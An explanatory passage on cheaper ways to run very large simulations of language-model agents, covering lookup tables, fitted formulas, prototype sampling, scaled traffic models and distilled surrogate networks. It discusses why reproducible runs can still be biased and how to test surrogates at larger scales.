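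However, a researcher usually has to switch to a newer model to get the full saving, and that model may behave differently in a group. Models differ widely in how strongly they follow a majority, for example. A company that wants to test the model it will deploy must pay that model's price. Cheaper models also make larger deployments affordable, so experiments may stay small relative to deployments.

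### Tables and fitted rules

The alternative is to question the language model a limited number of times and let something cheaper make the decisions in the large run. Flint and colleagues could do this almost without approximation, because an agent in their naming game can have only a limited number of memories. Each remembered encounter consists of the agent's own word and its partner's, which allows four combinations. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can therefore have

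1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories. Once a table holds the model's word probabilities for each one, a game of 20 rounds among a million agents involves 40 million choices but no further calls to the model.

The table contains every memory that a large group could produce, so a larger N never puts the agents in an unfamiliar situation. But the method works only for very simple agents. If agents remembered ten encounters, the table would need 1.4 million entries, and with five encounters and ten words it would need about 10 billion.

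Itkin uses a fitted formula instead of a table. In his version of the simulated economy EconAgent, twelve numbers describe how households decide, six for whether to work and six for how much to consume. These numbers set a baseline and determine how strongly the household's circumstances, the interest rate and a signal about the whole economy affect its decisions. He fits such formulas to the language model's answers, using between a few hundred and a few thousand prompts, which costs a few dollars. A laptop can then simulate any number of households.

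Itkin fits the formula only to individual decisions, so the behaviour of the whole economy can be used to test it. But some results, such as Okun's law (the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises), are useless as tests. EconAgent reproduces the law, but Itkin found that a policy with no economic behaviour in it does too, because in this model the law follows from the accounting. The simulation's Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and inflation, did depend on how the households behaved.

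### Representative agents

A simulator can also question a few agents and use their answers for many. According to Yang and colleagues, AgentTorch (2024) simulated 8.4 million people by asking the language model about types of people, such as age or gender groups. With 100 types, each step needs only 100 answers.

If the program copies one of those answers to everybody of a type, the population fluctuates like a group of at most 100 agents. If the model instead supplies a probability and the program draws each person's answer separately, people of the same type can differ, but an error about a type still affects all its members.

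Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, add a check on the representatives. They first sort the population into groups with similar profiles. Each round has four steps.

1. Query a sample of agents from each group, called prototypes, and also the agents with the most unusual profiles.
2. Give every other agent a weighted mixture of the answers from the prototypes most like it.
3. Query a random sample of those other agents, and compare their actual answers with the mixtures.
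4. Correct the population total by the average difference, and use more prototypes in the next round where the differences were large.

Suppose the mixtures predict that 60% of the population will avoid the subway. For the agents in the random sample, they predict 61%, but only 55% of those agents choose to avoid it. Subtracting this 6-point overestimate from the population figure gives a corrected total of 54%.

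The correction changes the reported total but not the individual agents' answers. Each agent's uncorrected answer goes into its own prompt and its neighbours' prompts in the next round, so errors can carry over.

With the default settings, APS uses 750 prototypes for 5,000 agents and about 15,700 for ten million. Zheng and colleagues tested it on ten million agents who responded over eight rounds to news of an imaginary chemical attack on a subway. A full simulation takes 80 million calls, but APS needed about 210,000, or 381 times fewer.

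In the last round, the forecast distribution of answers differed from that of the full simulation by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.094, where 0 means identical distributions. If the unit is bits, this is about the divergence between a 50–50 split and an 83–17 split, so the forecast may have been only roughly right. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because the ten million profiles were variations on about 90,000 survey respondents.

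### Simulating a sample of the population

Transport researchers had to limit the number of agents they simulated long before language models existed. Users of MATSim, an open-source traffic simulator, often simulate 1% or 10% of a city's travellers and reduce the capacity of every road in proportion. This gives the correct delay for a steady overload. If 700 cars reach a junction in an hour and 600 can pass, the remaining 100 take another ten minutes to clear. In a 1% sample, seven cars arrive and six can pass, and the remaining car also takes ten minutes to clear.

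Simulating only a sample of the cars makes delays caused by chance too long. Suppose that cars arrive at a junction at random, at an average of 540 an hour, and that each takes six seconds to pass. Queueing theory gives an average wait of 27 seconds. In a 10% sample, each simulated car stands for ten real ones and takes a minute to pass, so the average wait is four and a half minutes. In a 1% sample, it is 45 minutes. The waits grow because traffic arrives in larger lumps and the junction cannot recover the time it stands empty between them.

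Scaled-down simulations of services that match people with one another have a different bias. If a simulation includes one taxi in a hundred, the nearest free taxi is about ten times as far away, and two passengers who could share a ride are much harder to find. Reducing road capacity does not correct this.

A 1% sample of a population of LLM agents would have similar problems. Rescaling the surroundings helps with premise 6, but the sample is still a small experiment, so a forecast from it also depends on the other five premises.

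### A small network in place of a billion agents

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper model to simulate opinions in a far larger population. Their simulator, Light Society, gives each agent one of 10,000 profiles based on survey respondents and an opinion (agree, disagree or neutral) on a statement such as "The Earth is flat".

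They first had Gemini 2.0 Flash act out about 400,000 encounters for each statement. In an encounter, an influencer talks to another person, and the language model decides which opinion that person then holds. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from the two profiles and the two opinions. Training a small model to imitate a large one in this way is called distillation. Finally, they calculated the network's prediction for all

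10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million

possible encounters and stored the results, so that the simulation only has to look them up.

This table resembles the one for the naming game, but its entries are predictions. Gemini had acted out fewer than one in 2,000 of the possible encounters.

| Substitute | Calls to the language model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Table of probabilities, Flint and colleagues | 1,365 memories per model and word pair | Researchers can list every possible memory |
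| Fitted formula, Itkin | A few hundred to a few thousand | The formula holds in every situation that arises |
| Prototypes with checks, Zheng and colleagues | About 210,000 for ten million agents over eight rounds | Agents with similar profiles answer alike |
| Distilled network, Guan and colleagues | About 400,000 per statement | The network also predicts unfamiliar encounters correctly |

The billion agents form a network in which the 20% with the most links are influencers. In each of 100 rounds, 1% of the influencers contact all their neighbours who are not influencers. Influence runs only from influencers to these neighbours, so a neighbour that changes its opinion doesn't pass the new one on. Guan and colleagues attribute a late rise in agreement partly to converted neighbours persuading others, which this design does not seem to allow.

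### Why agreement between runs does not show accuracy

Guan and colleagues ran the billion-agent simulation five times with different random numbers. The standard deviation of each opinion's share never exceeded 0.006% of the share itself. They rightly conclude that the results are highly reproducible, but the design almost guarantees this, because agents that pass nothing on respond nearly independently. For 800 million independent agents with about a third holding each opinion, the 1/√N rule predicts a standard deviation of 0.005% of the share.

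In a second test, with a million agents, Gemini itself decided half the encounters. The variation was between 0.14% and 0.34%, or 38 to 56 times that in the first test. The smaller population can account for most of this increase, because a thousandfold reduction in population should by itself raise the variation about 32-fold. Guan and colleagues attribute the increase to randomness in the language model's answers.

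A surrogate can give nearly the same result on every run and still have a large bias. Suppose that in each round 10% of a statement's supporters turn against it and 10% of its opponents start supporting it. Support then settles at 50%. If a surrogate wrongly sets the first rate to 8%, support settles at 55.6%. With a billion agents, five runs of the surrogate would differ by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, and all five would be more than five percentage points too high.

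Guan and colleagues measured errors of this kind by comparing how often an encounter changes an opinion with the surrogate and with Gemini. For the statement that AI automation will cause mass unemployment, they compared the best version of each of five kinds of surrogate, judged by how well it predicted single encounters. The five predicted single encounters about equally well, but their rates of opinion change differed from Gemini's by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points.

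A surrogate can predict single encounters more accurately than another and still give a worse estimate of the overall rate of opinion change. Suppose Gemini changes an opinion in 25 of 100 encounters. A surrogate that misses ten of these changes and adds none predicts 90 encounters correctly, but it puts the rate at 15%. If another surrogate misses six changes and wrongly adds six, it predicts 88 encounters correctly and gets the rate of 25% right.

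Similarly, for a statement about a city on Mars, one version of the network scored slightly lower than another on single encounters but missed the rate by 2.5 points instead of 7.1. For the billion-agent runs, Guan and colleagues therefore chose a version that did well on both measures. Switching the language of the encounters from Chinese to French also moved Gemini's rate of change by 0.9 to 4.7 points, depending on the statement.

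The most direct test of the surrogate used a network of 10,000 agents. Gemini decided 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the encounters, and the surrogate decided the rest. Guan and colleagues describe the opinion curves as "qualitatively consistent", with nearly the same turning points. This is useful evidence, although curves that differ by a few points could also fit that description.

Going from 10,000 agents to a billion is a 100,000-fold extrapolation. It is fairly safe here because every encounter involves two agents, however many agents there are, and changed opinions don't spread. For the same reasons, a billion agents show little that a million would not.

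The same study's trust games are an even clearer example. One agent decides how much of $10 to send to an anonymous partner, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. Younger agents sent more than older ones, and Guan and colleagues report that the gap became more pronounced as the population grew. But in the one-shot game, pairs don't affect each other, so adding agents makes the estimate of the gap more precise without changing the expected gap.

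### Behaviour that only large groups would elicit

A fitted surrogate is reliable only in situations like those it was fitted to. Suppose a researcher fits one to agents in groups of 50, where no post can have more than 50 likes. Among a million agents, a popular post might have 100,000. The surrogate will still produce a response, but no data support that response. In OASIS, an initial dislike visibly affected the comments of 10,000 agents but not those of 100, so a surrogate fitted to the smaller group would probably have missed the effect.

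Surrogates also choose from a fixed list of actions. In Zhang and colleagues' community, one agent wrote to another, "Join forces with me for a guaranteed attack." A surrogate that can only agree, disagree or stay neutral cannot propose such an alliance, no matter how many copies interact.

Rare responses can also be missing from the training data. If Gemini gave a certain response once in a million encounters, there would be a 67% chance that none of the 400,000 training encounters contained it. In the billion-agent simulation, which has on the order of a billion encounters, Gemini itself would have given that response about a thousand times.

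Researchers can check for some of these failures cheaply by running the surrogate with a million agents, saving a sample of the situations that arise, and giving those situations to the language model. A thousand such questions would cost about $10 at OASIS's prompt length and GPT-4o's prices. If the model's answers differ from the surrogate's, researchers can refit the surrogate and run it again, because the new version may lead to different situations. The random samples in APS serve a similar purpose in every round. Such checks can still miss situations that real agents would create but the surrogate never does.

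Full runs at intermediate sizes can reveal some of those. At the same prices and token use per agent, 100 steps cost about $100 with 100 agents, $1,000 with 1,000 and $10,000 with 10,000. Together, these three runs cost about 1% as much as one run with a million agents.

A demanding version of the test would fit the surrogate only at the smallest size, then check how well it predicts the average outcome, variation between runs and settling time of larger groups. If its error does not grow with N, the case for using it with a million agents becomes much stronger. The test needs several runs at each size.

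Beyond 10,000 agents, the forecast would still rest on premise 2. A researcher could reduce the uncertainty by showing the language model situations that a million agents would produce, such as long threads, high counts and crowded markets. This works only for situations the researcher can describe in advance. It is much harder to test for behaviour that develops only after many agents have adapted to one another, because nobody knows what to put in the prompt.
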